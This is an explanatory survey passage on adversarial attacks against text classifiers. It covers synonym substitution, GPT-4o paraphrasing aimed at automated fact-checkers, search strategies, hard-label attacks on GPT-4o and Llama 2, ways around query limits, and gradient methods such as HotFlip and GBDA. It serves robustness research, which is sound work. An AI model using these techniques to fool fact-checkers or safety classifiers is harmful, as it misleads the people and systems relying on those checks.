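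These results can't be used to rank the attacks, because the papers used different texts, searches and limits on similarity. TextFooler's success rate on IMDB was 85.0% in Li, Ma and colleagues' experiments but 62.4% in Garg and Ramakrishnan's. Comparisons within one paper are more reliable. On AG News, Li, Zhang and colleagues found that TextFooler succeeded on 56.1% of texts and changed 23.3% of the words. BERT-Attack succeeded on 63.4% and changed 7.9%, while CLARE succeeded on 79.1% and changed 6.1%. Attacks that use masked models therefore seem to need fewer edits than those that use counter-fitted vectors, at least for news.

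A success in any of these experiments means only that the label changed and the text passed the automatic tests. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) concluded that 96% to 99% of the substitution attacks it analysed didn't preserve meaning. When Zang and colleagues loosened the limits on counter-fitted vectors, the success rate against BERT on SST-2 rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful examples that human readers still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%.

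### Rewriting whole sentences

Swapping words leaves the structure of a sentence mostly intact, but a paraphrase can change the word order, turn an active sentence into a passive one, or split one clause into two. Zang and colleagues cite, among other early examples, a 2018 network by Iyyer and colleagues for syntactically controlled paraphrase. The attacker gives the network a sentence and a target structure, and the network is meant to produce a sentence with the same content in that structure. The attacker can generate several versions this way and submit each to the classifier.

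The control covers a paraphrase's syntax but not its meaning. Zang and colleagues note that such paraphrases often look very different from the original and may not keep its label. A paraphrase changes many things at once, so the change that altered the meaning is harder to find and undo than in a word-level attack, which can test each substitute separately.

Large language models write much better paraphrases, and an attacker can direct them with ordinary instructions. Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, a study from April 2026, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite political claims so that automated fact-checkers would misjudge them. The attack had only hard-label access and could make at most ten queries per claim. It works in a loop:

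1. One copy of GPT-4o, the attacker, rewrites the claim according to a set of instructions.
2. The program checks the rewrite with two automatic similarity scores. It also asks GPT-4o whether the central assertion is unchanged, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini whether the text reads well.
3. The fact-checker labels the rewrite true or false.
4. If the rewrite fails a check or gets the correct label, a second copy of GPT-4o revises the attacker's instructions, using the results of all earlier attempts.

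Bethany and colleagues used 500 claims and four fact-checkers that look up evidence before they decide. Verifact, ICL and Perplexity rely on large language models, while ClaimBuster is an older system that matches keywords. For comparison, they also ran TextFooler, CLARE, DeepWordBug and TextBugger:

| Fact-checker | Full method | Without revised instructions | Best of the four older attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
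| Verifact | 40.3% | 35.9% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 30.4% | 20.1% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 95.0% | 26.6% |

The attack did nearly as well on most systems when the instructions stayed the same, so most of its success came from the rewriting. Revising the instructions helped most against ICL, where it added about 10 percentage points. The attack cost about 30 to 50 cents per claim and took 45 to 90 seconds.

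The results show that rewriting works with very little feedback, but the comparison with the older attacks doesn't show how well word substitution would do with direct access and its usual number of queries. The older attacks need output probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't provide, so the researchers ran them against a substitute RoBERTa classifier and relied on transfer. The researchers also limited these attacks to ten queries, whereas BERT-Attack, a similar word-level method, averaged 454 per film review in its original tests.

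Rewriting has a clear advantage in fluency. Researchers often measure fluency by perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to a language model. In Li, Zhang and colleagues' tests on Yelp reviews, TextFooler raised the average perplexity from 51.5 to 163.3, and even CLARE raised it to 83.5. GPT-4o's successful rewrites had a perplexity of between 73 and 111, compared with 207 for the human-written claims. The rewrites were also harder to read and 28% to 54% longer.

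Rewriting sentences gives less control over meaning than replacing words. Successful rewrites often contained hedges such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". If the false claim that a law raised taxes is rewritten to say that it "potentially" raised taxes, the weaker claim could be true, and a fact-checker that accepts it may be right. The check on the central assertion is supposed to catch this, but GPT-4o both writes the text and performs the check. Three annotators helped to set the similarity thresholds using 200 other pairs of claims, but nobody checked the successful rewrites. The true success rates could therefore be considerably lower than the reported ones.

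An intermediate approach uses a language model to generate rewrites and a search program to choose among them. Bethany and colleagues describe an earlier attack of this kind, TREPAT, but it needs the victim model's output probabilities.

### Substitution in Arabic

All four sources depend on resources in the language of the text being attacked. HowNet covers only English and Chinese, and counter-fitting needs lists of synonyms and antonyms. *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) describes a successor to counter-fitting that can also use word pairs linking different languages. A masked model needs a lot of text in the right language and, ideally, the right dialect.

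Substitution is harder in Arabic. One word can express tense, number and gender as well as its basic meaning, so a substitute has to match all of them. Short vowels are written with optional marks called diacritics, and different marks can turn the same letters into different words. Arabic also has about 25 dialects, so a substitute from standard Arabic may look odd in a dialect text.

Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad (2026), in *Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models*, tested how five BERT-style models classify the sentiment of tweets in standard and dialectal Arabic. They took word substitutes from AraBERT, a masked model trained mainly on standard Arabic. In a separate attack, they replaced conjunctions with similar ones, and in a third they paraphrased each tweet with AraT5, an Arabic text-generation model. The table gives each model's accuracy:

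| Victim model | No attack | Masked-model substitution | Conjunctions | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT | 94% | 81% | 36% | 14% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 60% | 97.5% | 14% |
| CaMeLBERT | 95% | 70.7% | 73.5% | 22% |
| mBERT | 87% | 47.8% | 83% | 28% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 50% | 55% | 11% |

Substitute words disrupted AraBERT least when AraBERT itself had generated them. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that a similar result in English may occur because the classifier was built from the same model that generated the words. Conjunctions affected AraBERT far more than MARBERT, whose training data included dialects and informal tweets.

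A character-level attack that added diacritics reduced AraBERT's accuracy even more, from 94% to 2%, perhaps because the tweets used to train the classifiers had none. MARBERT's accuracy fell only to 94%.

The paraphrase results are weak evidence of a successful attack, though they look dramatic. The average similarity score between the original and the paraphrase was 61%, which Alajmi and colleagues take as a sign that the meaning survived. But 61% is low on their scale, where two texts whose vectors are at right angles score 50%. In their own example, a sentence that says a friend is someone who comforts you in hard times becomes, roughly, "the friend in hard times", which loses the verb and most of the meaning.

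The accuracies are also suspiciously low. Alajmi and colleagues used the same paraphrases for every model, without tailoring them to any. If the paraphrases had only removed the sentiment, a model choosing between two labels should still have been right about half the time. Accuracy of 11% to 28% suggests that many of the paraphrases reversed the sentiment, or that the researchers kept mainly those that fooled a model.

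## Searching for a successful edit with queries alone

An attacker with a list of substitutes for each word still has to decide which ones to combine. If each of n words has k substitutes and can also be left unchanged, there are (k + 1)ⁿ possible texts. An attacker with score-based access can use the scores to guide the search, because each query shows whether an edit moved the model closer to an error, even if the label stayed the same.

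### Greedy search with word importance ranking

The most common search changes one word at a time and starts with the words that matter most to the victim model. To find them it uses word importance ranking, which orders the words by how much the model's score changes when the attacker removes or masks each one. In the steps below, p is the model's probability for the correct label:

1. Query the model with the original text and record p.
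2. For each word, query the text without that word. The fall in p is the word's importance.
3. Sort the words from most to least important.
4. Take the next word on the list, generate its substitutes, and discard those that fail the constraints.
5. Query the current text with each remaining substitute in place.
6. If any substitute changes the label, stop and return that text.
7. Otherwise, keep the substitute that gives the lowest p, provided that p has fallen, and go back to step 4.
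8. If the list runs out, the attack has failed.

This takes at most 1 + n + nk queries for a text of n words with k substitutes per word. A 200-word review with ten substitutes per word needs at most 2,201 queries, although the number of possible texts has more than 200 digits.

In a hypothetical example, a sentiment classifier gives "A perfect film with a clever plot" a 0.95 probability of being positive. The sentence has four content words, each with three substitutes.

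| Query | Text submitted | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | original | 0.95 |
| 2 | without "perfect" | 0.70 |
| 3 | without "film" | 0.93 |
| 4 | without "clever" | 0.78 |
| 5 | without "plot" | 0.91 |
| 6 | "perfect" → "flawless" | 0.81 |
| 7 | "perfect" → "faultless" | 0.58 |
| 8 | "perfect" → "spotless" | 0.69 |
| 9 | "faultless", and "clever" → "smart" | 0.46 |
| 10 | "faultless", and "clever" → "cunning" | 0.41 |
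| 11 | "faultless", and "clever" → "canny" | 0.55 |

Removing "perfect" lowers the probability most, so the attack starts there and keeps "faultless" as the replacement. It then replaces "clever" with "cunning", which lowers the probability to 0.41 and flips the label. The attack has used 11 queries, while there are 4⁴ = 256 possible texts.

### TextFooler

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, by Jin and colleagues. It scores a word's importance by how much deleting the word lowers the correct label's probability. If the deletion also changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in the new label's probability. With only two labels, one probability rises by as much as the other falls, so this addition doubles the score.

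TextFooler ranks every word and only then drops function words such as "the". It would therefore have used seven queries instead of four to rank the words in the example sentence, for a total of 14. It considers up to 50 near-synonyms per word and discards those that are a different part of speech or that change an automatic similarity score too much. These checks run on the attacker's computer and use no queries.

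When several substitutes flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one that leaves the text most similar to the original. In the example, "smart" and "cunning" both flip the label. A search based only on probabilities would choose "cunning", but TextFooler would probably choose "smart", which is closer in meaning to "clever". If no substitute flips the label, TextFooler keeps the one that most lowers the correct label's probability.

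Jin and colleagues attacked BERT classifiers on 1,000 texts from each of five datasets:

| Dataset | Average length | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (short film reviews) | 20 words | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| AG News | 43 words | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Yelp reviews | 152 words | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| IMDB reviews | 215 words | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
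| Fake-news articles | 885 words | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

The number of queries grows roughly linearly with text length, at five to eight per word. An LSTM and a convolutional network did even worse than BERT, with accuracy falling below 4% on every dataset except fake news, where it fell to about 16%. Fake news was the hardest dataset to attack for all three models because the attack could easily make a real article look fake but had trouble doing the reverse.

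### Cheaper and more thorough rankings

Attacks differ in how they measure a word's importance. DeepWordBug masks each word with an unknown-word token instead of deleting it. PWWS multiplies the effect of masking a word by the effect of its best substitute, which avoids wasting effort on important words that have no useful substitutes. However, it must try every substitute for every word before making its first change.

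In *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2021) object that deleting words to rank them changes the meaning of the text. The attacker can't tell whether the score changed because the word was important or because the remaining text was odd. Ranking also takes one query per word, so long texts need many queries.

Their own ranking gets most of its information without querying the victim. A separate model, trained on different data, estimates how much each word matters to the classification. To measure the effect of replacing a word, the attack substitutes other words for it, groups similar resulting texts using locality-sensitive hashing, and queries only one text from each group. Each word's score is the product of the two measures. The attack used 75% fewer queries on average than earlier ones, and its success rate was less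 than 2% lower. However, the attacker needs a suitable dataset to train the separate model.

### Beam search

All of these rankings fix the order of the words in advance, and the attack never reconsiders a substitution. Beam search avoids committing itself so early by keeping several partly edited texts at once. The number it keeps, b, is the beam width:

1. Start with the original text.
2. Generate every text that differs from a kept text by one further substitution, and query them all.
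3. If the one with the lowest p has the wrong label, stop and return it.
4. Otherwise, keep the b texts with the lowest p and go back to step 2.

With a width of one, this is greedy search without a ranking. In the example above, the first round would try all 12 substitutes, and the second would try the nine for the three remaining words. Including the query for the original, that makes 22 queries, twice as many as before. A width of two would take up to 31.

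The extra queries help when two substitutions work well together but the first has little effect alone. Greedy search discards the first substitution if another scores better, while beam search may keep both as candidates. However, the number of queries grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text has more words to try in each round and may need more rounds.

### Genetic search

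A genetic algorithm keeps a whole population of edited texts and combines them. Alzantot and colleagues built their attack around a routine called Perturb, which changes one word. Perturb picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms. It takes the eight nearest neighbours, keeps the four that best fit the surrounding text according to a language model, and queries the victim to find which of them most raises the probability of the label the attacker wants. The full search works as follows:

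1. Apply Perturb to the original 60 times to create the first generation.
2. Score each text by its probability for the attacker's label. If the best text already gets that label, stop.
3. Copy the best text unchanged into the next generation.
4. To fill the other 59 places, draw pairs of parents, with higher-scoring texts more likely to be drawn. Build a child by taking each word at random from one parent or the other, then apply Perturb to the child.
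5. Go back to step 2, for at most 20 generations.

Choosing among four candidates for each of 60 texts over 20 generations can take nearly 5,000 queries, but the search can combine useful edits from different texts. When Alzantot and colleagues applied Perturb repeatedly to each film review, without a population, the attack succeeded on 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words. The full algorithm succeeded on 97% and changed 14.7%.

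### Particle swarm search

Particle swarm search also keeps a population, but each text moves towards the best texts found so far instead of producing children. Zang and colleagues adapted the method from continuous spaces, where each particle has a position and a velocity. In their version, a particle's position is a whole text, and each word has its own velocity v, which controls how likely that word is to change.

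1. Create 60 particles by making one random substitution in the original for each. Give every word a random velocity between −1 and 1.
2. Query every particle. Record the best text each particle has reached and the best text that any particle has reached.
3. Stop if any particle gets the attacker's label.
4. Update the velocity of each word:

v ← ωv + (1 − ω)(a + b)

Here a is 1 if the word matches the one in the particle's own best text and −1 if it doesn't, and b is defined the same way for the best text overall. The weight ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search.

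5. Decide at random whether the particle moves towards its own best text, and then whether it moves towards the overall best. In a move, it copies each word with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ).
6. Sometimes make one more random substitution, less often the more words have already changed, and go back to step 2.

When a word differs from both the particle's own best text and the overall best, its velocity drifts towards −2. The chance of copying there is about 12%, so particles approach the best texts gradually. Early in the search, particles mostly move towards their own best texts, which keeps the population varied. Later they gather around the overall best.

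Zang and colleagues compared the swarm search with the genetic algorithm and a greedy search based on PWWS, using the same WordNet substitutes for all three. Against BERT on the short film reviews of SST-2, greedy search succeeded on 64.6%, the genetic algorithm on 78.4% and the swarm on 80.9%. On the longer IMDB reviews, the figures were 73.0%, 92.9% and 96.2%. They didn't test beam search or give each method the same number of queries.

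### A benchmark of search methods

Published attacks often introduce a new search together with new substitutes or constraints. In TextFooler's original comparison with the genetic attack, for example, the two attacks used different tests of whether a candidate was acceptable. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, isolated the effect of the search by running every search method with the same substitutes, constraints and victim models.

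The experiments used three sets of word-substitution rules, based on counter-fitted vectors, HowNet and WordNet. All three required a substitute to be the same part of speech and the text to score at least 0.9 on an automatic similarity test. Each search could change a word only once. The attacks targeted BERT and LSTM classifiers trained on Yelp reviews, MR film reviews and the sentence pairs of SNLI, a natural language inference dataset.

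The table gives the results for BERT with WordNet substitutes. Each cell shows the success rate and the average number of queries per successful attack. In the second column, n is the number of words, k the number of substitutes per word, b the beam width, s the population size and g the number of generations or rounds.

| Search | Queries grow with | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word order | nk | 53.9%, 118 | 53.4%, 24 |
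| Ranking by deletion, as in TextFooler | nk | 54.3%, 238 | 54.0%, 40 |
| Ranking as in PWWS | nk | 58.2%, 395 | 58.2%, 71 |
| Greedy without ranking | n²k | 63.2%, 1,480 | 59.4%, 69 |
| Beam search, width 8 | bn²k | 67.3%, 9,674 | 65.8%, 303 |
| Genetic algorithm | gsk | 62.1%, 8,257 | 65.6%, 1,063 |
| Particle swarm | gsnk | 74.9%, 28,971 | 65.4%, 2,078 |

Beam search and particle swarm search had the highest success rates overall. Averaged over the experiments, excluding one extreme case, particle swarm search used 6.3 times as many queries as beam search with a width of eight, and its success rate was only 1.2% higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than this beam search in 11 of 15 experiments and had a higher success rate in only one. PWWS used more queries than plain greedy search in 8 of the 15 experiments and was on average less successful.

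Yoo and colleagues also measured the success rate under different query budgets, up to 20,000 queries per text for Yelp and 3,000 for the shorter datasets. On Yelp and MR, searches with a word importance ranking had the highest success rates when the budget was small. Plain greedy search and beam search overtook them as the budget grew, while the genetic algorithm and the swarm lagged behind. On SNLI, where the texts were very short, ranking didn't save enough queries to make up for those it used, and other methods did better even at the smallest budgets.

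They recommend beam search for texts of one or two sentences and word importance ranking for texts longer than a few sentences. If the number of queries doesn't matter, beam search or particle swarm optimization is the better choice for getting the highest success rate on long texts.

The benchmark also differs from the TextFooler paper on how much ranking helps. When Jin and colleagues made TextFooler pick words at random and change the same share of them as before, BERT's accuracy under attack on MR rose from 11.5% to 68.3%. In the table above, random order succeeds almost as often as ranking by deletion, probably because the benchmark let a random search continue until it had changed every word it could. Ranking then mainly reduces the number of edits. On Yelp with counter-fitted vectors, successful attacks changed 6.9% of the words with ranking by deletion, 8.2% with random order, and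 3.2% with beam search.

The rules for acceptable edits affected the success rate more than the choice of search method did. On Yelp reviews, ranking by deletion succeeded against BERT on 33.7% of texts with counter-fitted vectors and on 91.9% with HowNet. With counter-fitted vectors, the best and worst search methods were only 17 percentage points apart.

### A genetic attack from 2026

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, June 2026) introduced a genetic attack called GAversary. It stores each candidate as a short list of replacements instead of a full text. To change a word, it looks for substitutes that fit with up to four words on either side, then keeps the one that moves the classifier's output furthest towards an error.

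They compared GAversary with BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT, and with A2T, which ranks words by gradient. The results for BERT on MR film reviews, where the original accuracy was 84.2%, were:

| Attack | Accuracy under attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 59.8% | 12.0% | 18 |
| BAE | 36.5% | 13.7% | 63 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 20.7% | 133 |

On news items GAversary's lead was smaller. It lowered BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 73.2%, compared with 81.6% for BAE.

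GAversary has no constraint on part of speech or similarity, so it could use edits that the other two attacks had to reject. These results therefore don't show that the genetic search is better. Some of its edits were bad, such as replacing "the" with "per" several times, although it is supposed to leave function words alone. TextFooler reduced a similar BERT classifier's accuracy to 11.5% on the same dataset while changing fewer words, though it used slightly more queries. Singh and colleagues also give the population size as 60 in one place and 20 in another, which makes the query counts harder to interpret.

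### When only the label is visible

All the searches so far need output probabilities. With hard-label access, the classifier would still return "positive" after the attacker removed "perfect" from the example sentence or made almost any other single change, so the attacker couldn't tell which words matter. The attacker can instead start with a heavily edited text that the classifier already mislabels and make it more like the original. Lowd and Meek's attack on spam filters used a similar idea to search for a message that was only just classified as spam.

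Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, introduced the first word-substitution attack of this kind. It has three stages:

1. Replace randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms until the label changes. Give up if 30% of the words have changed and the label hasn't.
2. Try restoring each original word separately, and note which restorations leave the label wrong. Starting with the one that makes the text most similar to the original, restore these words one after another until a restoration would bring back the correct label.
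3. Improve what remains with a genetic algorithm. It scores texts by their similarity to the original and discards any that the model labels correctly.

The invented example has seven words, so the 30% limit would allow only two changes. Without that limit, the first stage might produce "A faultless movie with a cunning storyline", which the classifier labels negative. The attacker restores "film" and then "plot", and the label stays negative. Restoring "clever" or "perfect" would make the label positive again, so the result is "A faultless film with a cunning plot". Greedy search also tried this text, but here the attacker found it without seeing any probabilities.

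On IMDB reviews, the edited texts differed from the originals in 20.1% of their words after the first stage. Restoring words reduced this to 6.0%, and the genetic algorithm reduced it to 3.1%. The complete attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.0% to 1.1%, whereas TextFooler lowered it to 13.6% and changed 6.1% of the words. The attack did better than TextFooler with less information, perhaps because its genetic algorithm could run for up to 100 rounds and it favored similar texts without requiring a minimum similarity. TextFooler does require a minimum.

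### Reducing the number of queries

Bethany and colleagues note that research on hard-label attacks has since concentrated on using fewer queries. In *HQA-Attack*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that the genetic algorithm wastes queries maintaining a large population. Other attacks estimate gradients from the labels, and inaccurate estimates also waste queries.

HQA-Attack improves the restoring stage by working out again, after each restoration, which original word would now increase the similarity most. For words that it can't restore, it looks for a better synonym:

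1. Try a few random synonyms and keep the one that makes the text most similar to the original while the label stays wrong.
2. Compare this word with some of its own synonyms, using only the similarity score, to estimate which direction in the embedding space would increase the similarity further.
3. Choose a replacement that lies in that direction, provided that the label stays wrong.

The second step needs no queries, and the attack doesn't have to test every synonym.

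According to *TextHacker* (2022), earlier hard-label attacks used the label only to check whether an edit had worked, not to learn about the victim. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, July 2026) makes more use of it. LBA starts with random substitutions, like the others, then repeatedly proposes a random change to one of the altered words. It counts the label flips each position has taken part in and combines this with a quality score based on similarity, grammar, fluency and the share of words changed. It queries the victim only about proposals that pass a random test weighted towards high scores. Unlike a greedy search, it can return to a word it has already changed.

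Guo and colleagues gave each attack a fixed number of queries, including those for the initial text. These are the results for BERT on Yelp reviews:

| Attack | Success, 200 queries | Words changed | Success, 600 queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler (sees probabilities) | 32.2% | 7.7% | 80.1% | 8.3% |
| First hard-label attack | 97.1% | 34.2% | 99.6% | 20.2% |
| HQA-Attack | 97.1% | 23.7% | 99.6% | 12.9% |
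| LBA | 97.1% | 8.2% | 99.6% | 6.6% |

The three hard-label attacks have the same success rate because they all begin with the same random substitutions, which usually flip the label within a few queries. They use the remaining queries to bring the text closer to the original. TextFooler starts from the original text and has no successful edit until its last substitution. With 200 queries for a review of about 150 words, it uses most of them to rank the words by importance.

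LBA also worked on language models prompted to classify texts. With 50 queries per text, it changed GPT-4o's label on 71.7% of MR reviews and the older Llama 2's on 89.6%.

### What query limits do

Suppose a service allows 100 queries a day. At the averages above, TextFooler would need about 12 days for one IMDB review, and particle swarm search would need more than nine months for one Yelp review. LBA could produce a usable text for a Yelp review in two days.

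Such a limit slows an attack, but an attacker with several accounts can get around it. A limit on the number of similar texts, whichever account they come from, would be harder to avoid. If it stopped an attack after 50 queries per text, TextFooler would succeed on 13.7% of MR reviews, compared with 73.2% after 150. The hard-label attacks would still succeed on 90.7%. Hiding the probabilities would stop TextFooler but not the hard-label attacks.

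A tight query limit makes hard-label attacks produce worse results, because the attacker has less opportunity to restore the original words. When Maheshwary and colleagues ran their attack at full length, people gave the original label to 96% of the altered IMDB reviews. When Guo and colleagues limited the same attack to 700 queries, ten volunteers gave the original label to only 64.4%. For LBA, the figure was 90.6% on IMDB but only 70.4% on the shorter MR reviews with 100 queries.

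An attacker can avoid the limit by searching against a substitute model and submitting only the finished text, but this works less often. Jin and colleagues found that BERT correctly classified about 88% to 90% of the IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool an LSTM or a convolutional network. The attacks transferred better on the short sentence pairs of SNLI, where BERT got 59% to 68% right.

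## Using the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can use the model's gradient to roughly estimate the effects of all candidate edits at once, instead of submitting each one to the model.

### The HotFlip estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) introduced the estimate in *HotFlip*. The estimate uses the loss, a number that increases as the model's output gets further from the correct label. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss. The attacker keeps the weights fixed and looks for a change to the text that raises the loss.

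Suppose that a position in the text holds token a, whose vector is e_a. Let J(e) be the loss when that position has the vector e and the rest of the text stays the same. The gradient g lists how fast J rises as each number in the vector increases from its value in e_a. For a small change to the vector, the loss changes by roughly the change in each number times its rate, added up over all the numbers. Replacing a with b changes the vector by e_b − e_a, so:

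J(e_b) − J(e_a) ≈ (e_b − e_a) · g

For example, let e_a = (0.5, 0.5) and g = (1, −2), and compare two candidates:

| Candidate's vector | Change from e_a | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.4, −0.4) | 0.4 × 1 + (−0.4) × (−2) = +1.2 |
| (0.2, 0.9) | (−0.3, 0.4) | −0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −1.1 |

The first candidate should push the model towards an error, and the second should make it more confident in the correct label.

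Ebrahimi and colleagues write the formula using one-hot vectors. Each token's vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Replacing a with b moves the 1 from a's place to b's, so the estimate is the gradient at b's place minus the gradient at a's. The gradient at b's place equals e_b · g, and likewise for a, so the two formulas agree.

A 20-token text and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allow about 600,000 single-token swaps. Testing them all takes about 600,000 queries. The gradient estimate takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model), one backward pass (which computes the gradient), and some arithmetic that takes little compute.

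The estimate is unreliable because it assumes that the loss keeps rising at its initial rate, and two tokens are seldom close together. Suppose that the true change in loss, a fraction t of the way from e_a to the first candidate, is 1.2t − 1.5t². A tenth of the way along, the estimate is 0.12 and the true change is 0.105, but the attacker can't stop there because there is no token at that point. At the candidate, the estimate is +1.2, but the loss has fallen by 0.3.

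Attackers therefore use the estimate to shortlist candidate texts, then run the model on each one. *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* (He and Glass, 2018) searched for inputs that make dialogue models produce insults. For each position, it tested the 100 most promising tokens, about 1% of the vocabulary.

### HotFlip on characters and words

HotFlip was designed mainly for character-level models. It uses beam search and computes a new gradient after each edit. It treats an insertion or deletion as a series of substitutions, since every later character in the word shifts by one position.

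Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked a character-level news classifier. They changed at most 10% of the characters in each text and allowed only edits that produced a word outside the vocabulary. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the label from World to Science/Technology with 95% confidence. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the texts, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. When 50% confidence was enough, the attack changed an average of 4.2% of the characters. People's accuracy in labelling the texts fell only from 87.5% on the originals to 85.7% on the altered versions.

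HotFlip did much better than an attack that tried random character changes, but the random attack is a weak baseline because it doesn't look for the important words first, as DeepWordBug does.

HotFlip was far less effective on words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed one or two swaps per text and required each substitute to have the same part of speech as the original word and a similar vector. They found adversarial examples for only 2% of the film reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Morris and colleagues later ran TextAttack's version of HotFlip against an LSTM with 77.3% accuracy. It lowered the accuracy to 64.6%, while TextFooler, which has no limit on the number of words it changes, lowered it to 2.2%.

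Strict constraints explain only part of HotFlip's weakness. *TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) compared HotFlip with a greedy search that ranks words by querying the model, and gave both the same substitutes. On the short film reviews of SST-2, HotFlip succeeded against BERT on 56.1% of texts and the greedy search on 87.8%. Against RoBERTa, the figures were 23.3% and 91.1%. So the first-order estimate seems to be a poor guide for these larger models unless the attacker checks it with real queries.

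### Moving through vector space

The attacker could instead treat the embeddings as ordinary numbers, as in an attack on images. The attack takes many small steps along the gradient until the model makes an error, then replaces each altered vector with the nearest token. Gradient attacks on numeric inputs, such as those in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), leave the user to convert the vectors back to tokens.

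Rounding to the nearest token often removes the effect. In the example above, a small step of 0.05 times the gradient moves the vector from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.4). The nearest token is still a, so rounding undoes the edit. A longer search may end at a point that the model misclassifies but that is far from every token. Rounding then produces a different input, and the model may not make the same error on it.

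Rounding optimised vectors to real tokens can make an attack fail completely. In *Seq2Sick*, Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) tried to make a summarisation model include chosen keywords in its output. When they searched freely and rounded at the end, all 100 attempts failed. He and Glass tried to make a dialogue model produce 500 ordinary replies. They found vectors that produced 95% of the replies. When they optimised one-hot vectors with a penalty that favoured a single nonzero entry, the figure was 63.4%. After rounding to real tokens, the success rate was 0%.

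Both experiments required a specific output from a model that generates text, which is harder than making a classifier choose any wrong label. Rounding probably does less damage to attacks on classifiers. Papernot and colleagues' attack on a film review classifier, for instance, still worked after rounding to dictionary words.

One remedy is to round during the search, so that each step starts from real tokens. Cheng and colleagues do this after every step and add two penalties to the loss, one to keep the vectors close to real tokens and one to limit how many words change. *SemAttack* (2022) also converts the altered vectors back to tokens in every iteration. *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (2021) describes an attack that decodes the altered representation into text instead of looking up the nearest token.

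### Optimising probabilities instead of tokens

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) introduce GBDA in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*. This attack avoids the final rounding by searching for a probability distribution over texts instead of a single text. Each position i has a score Θᵢⱼ for every token j in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The scores are continuous, so the attacker can use gradients to adjust them, and every text drawn from the distribution consists of real tokens.

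The remaining difficulty is that drawing a token is an all-or-nothing choice with no gradient. GBDA replaces it with a smooth approximation called the Gumbel-softmax. It adds random noise γᵢⱼ from a Gumbel distribution to each score, divides by a temperature T, and applies the softmax:

π̃ᵢⱼ = exp((Θᵢⱼ + γᵢⱼ)/T) / Σᵥ exp((Θᵢᵥ + γᵢᵥ)/T)

Always picking the token with the highest noisy score would draw each token with exactly the right probability. The softmax approximates that choice, more closely at lower temperatures. If two tokens have noisy scores of 2.1 and 1.6, their weights are 0.62 and 0.38 at T = 1, but 0.993 and 0.007 at T = 0.1. The victim model receives the weighted average of the token vectors. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already used the Gumbel approach against text classifiers in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*.

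GBDA minimises the average of the following sum over random draws:

adversarial loss + λ_lm × (negative log-likelihood) + λ_sim × (1 − BERTScore)

- The adversarial loss is max(z_y − z_other + κ, 0), where z_y is the model's score for the correct label and z_other is its highest score for any other label. The loss reaches zero when a wrong label leads by at least κ.
- The negative log-likelihood comes from a language model and is lower for more fluent text.
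- BERTScore measures similarity by matching each token of the original to the most similar token of the new text, using vectors that depend on context.

The two λ values set the weights of the fluency and similarity terms. In one example, GBDA changed "The European Commission" to "Thecom Commission" without the fluency term and to "The eurozone Union" with it.

The attack has three stages:

1. Give each original token a high initial score, so that the first draws are close to the original text.
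2. Adjust the scores for 100 steps, using ten random draws per step.
3. Draw real texts from the finished distribution until the model mislabels one.

For a white-box attack, Guo and colleagues drew at most 100 texts. They also tested transfer by optimising the distribution against GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model that they had fine-tuned as a classifier, and then submitting up to 1,000 draws to BERT. That second attack needs only hard-label access to BERT. The table gives BERT's accuracy, with the average number of queries in brackets:

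| Dataset | No attack | GBDA, white-box | GBDA, from GPT-2 | BERT-Attack | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 95.1% | 2.5% | 8.8% (107) | 10.6% (213) | 12.6% (357) |
| Yelp | 97.3% | 4.7% | 2.6% (43) | 5.1% (273) | 6.6% (743) |
| IMDB | 93.0% | 3.0% | 8.5% (116) | 11.4% (454) | 13.6% (1,134) |

The distributions from GPT-2 also worked against other models. On IMDB, they lowered ALBERT's accuracy to 13.1%, XLNet's to 12.1% and RoBERTa's to 17.4%.

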